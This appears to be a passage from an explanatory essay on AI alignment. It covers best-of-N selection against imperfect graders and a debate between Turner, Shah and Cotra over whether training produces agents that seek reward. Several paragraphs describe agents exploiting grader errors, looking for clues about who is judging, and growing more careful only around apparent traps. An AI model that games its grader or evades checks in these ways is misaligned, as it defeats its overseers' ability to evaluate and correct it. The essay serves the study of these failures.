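Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-N even with an imperfect reward model. They measure success by *win-rate*, or how often the chosen answer beats another, and prove that properly tuned best-of-N is optimal under mild conditions. This is compatible with the paper on caution, which Block co-wrote, because tuning can prevent the worst over-optimization. But win-rate ignores how bad a failure is. If the chosen answer is slightly better 95 times in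 100 and disastrous the other five, its win-rate is 95%. That may be acceptable for a chatbot's phrasing but not for an agent that can delete files.

Abundant computation matters most when a grader's errors are rare but large. If one plan in 10,000 would fool the grader completely, a person who considers three plans can safely ignore the flaw. An agent that compares 100,000 plans will almost certainly come across one that exploits it, so the agent needs a more reliable grader.

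Deeper search does not necessarily help. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) points out that most search methods for language models, including relatives of AlphaZero's, assume that the score perfectly measures what the user wants. In chess, a long enough search reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine who has won, but a search for the best business plan ends with another estimate of how good the plan is.

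Developers can also train a model to directly produce the kind of answer that selection would have picked. The model may learn the selector's mistakes as habits, much as Leela's policy learns from the results of its search. It could then give an overrated answer on its first attempt, without comparing alternatives.

### What the example of people can prove

People are capable planners, but they mostly don't search for whatever they rate highest, so a capable agent doesn't have to either. This shows only what is possible, and developers need to know what their training is likely to produce.

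A commenter on Turner's essay distinguished how an agent thinks from how developers get it to think that way. Turner was arguing about how an agent should think, for example that it should want diamonds and not a high rating for its diamond plans. He didn't claim that any particular training method would produce such an agent. People provide evidence about ways of thinking, but the third premise also depends on training.

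Shah replied that developers have to solve both problems, since an agent trained to want diamonds directly could still loosen its standard for a diamond, as his manufacturer might. He also saw an advantage in an agent that aims at its developers' evaluation, because developers who don't yet know whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires can give high ratings to plans that help them decide. He thought it unclear which kind of agent would be better to build.

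The commenter answered that developers can train an agent with a grader without making it aim to please the grader. People have taught a program to do a backflip by judging its attempts. Nobody had to define a backflip, and the commenter thinks the program learned to do one, not to please the judges. The example shows that training with a grader can work as intended, but the program probably had no idea that judges existed. An agent that understands how its developers train it could learn to please the grader instead.

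Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, argues that an agent trained against a grader would probably learn to work out how to maximize its reward. In the *Appendices* to her essay on the blog Cold Takes, she imagines a company that trains a powerful agent on very varied tasks, scored by people and automated checks. If the tasks were all similar, the agent could get by on simple habits such as doing something reasonable, but no set of habits covers every case in varied training. She expects the agent to do better by asking itself, "How can I figure out how to maximize reward in this episode?" The advantage grows with the number of unfamiliar tasks.

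Suppose habits earn 90% of the available reward on familiar tasks and 30% on unfamiliar ones, while working out how to maximise reward earns 85% and 70%. Habits earn more on average as long as fewer than one task in nine is unfamiliar. Above that share, training favours the agent that works out how to get reward.

Cotra thinks the obvious remedies would change the agent's strategy but not its aim. If developers used a wider range of judges, the agent would look for clues about who is judging. If the judges were better informed, it would act as if the best of them were always watching and exploit whatever they still got wrong. Developers could also set traps by giving the agent chances to cheat and penalising it when it takes them. That would make it more careful, but perhaps only about chances that look like traps.

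Her argument is strongest as a case against habits. An agent that planned how to do the task well could be as flexible as one that planned how to maximise reward. The two would score differently only where the grader is wrong. If that happens on 2% of tasks, the reward-seeker gains at most 2 points in 100. It is uncertain whether training would favour such a small advantage, but the advantage is larger when graders are poor or tasks are too hard to do honestly.

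Turner has also questioned whether training reliably finds the highest-scoring behaviour. He cites a comparison between a network that learned directly from data and one of the same size that learned to imitate a larger network. The imitator did better, so direct training had missed a better solution that a network of that size could represent. Cotra responds to this kind of doubt by arguing that anyone who expects a powerful model not to pursue reward is claiming to know a particular way that training falls short. She would want to see researchers correctly predict such shortfalls many times.

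She would change her mind if, for example, researchers showed that a model can recognise red, rewarded it for approaching red objects, and correctly predicted that it would approach purple ones instead. The equivalent for graders would be correctly predicting that a model will do the job honestly even though it knows how to exploit its grader and training rewards exploitation. The low cheating rates of some recent models do not meet that standard, because their developers also work to prevent and detect cheating during training. The o3 experiments come closer to testing her view, and in them the model's preference for the grader grew as training went on.
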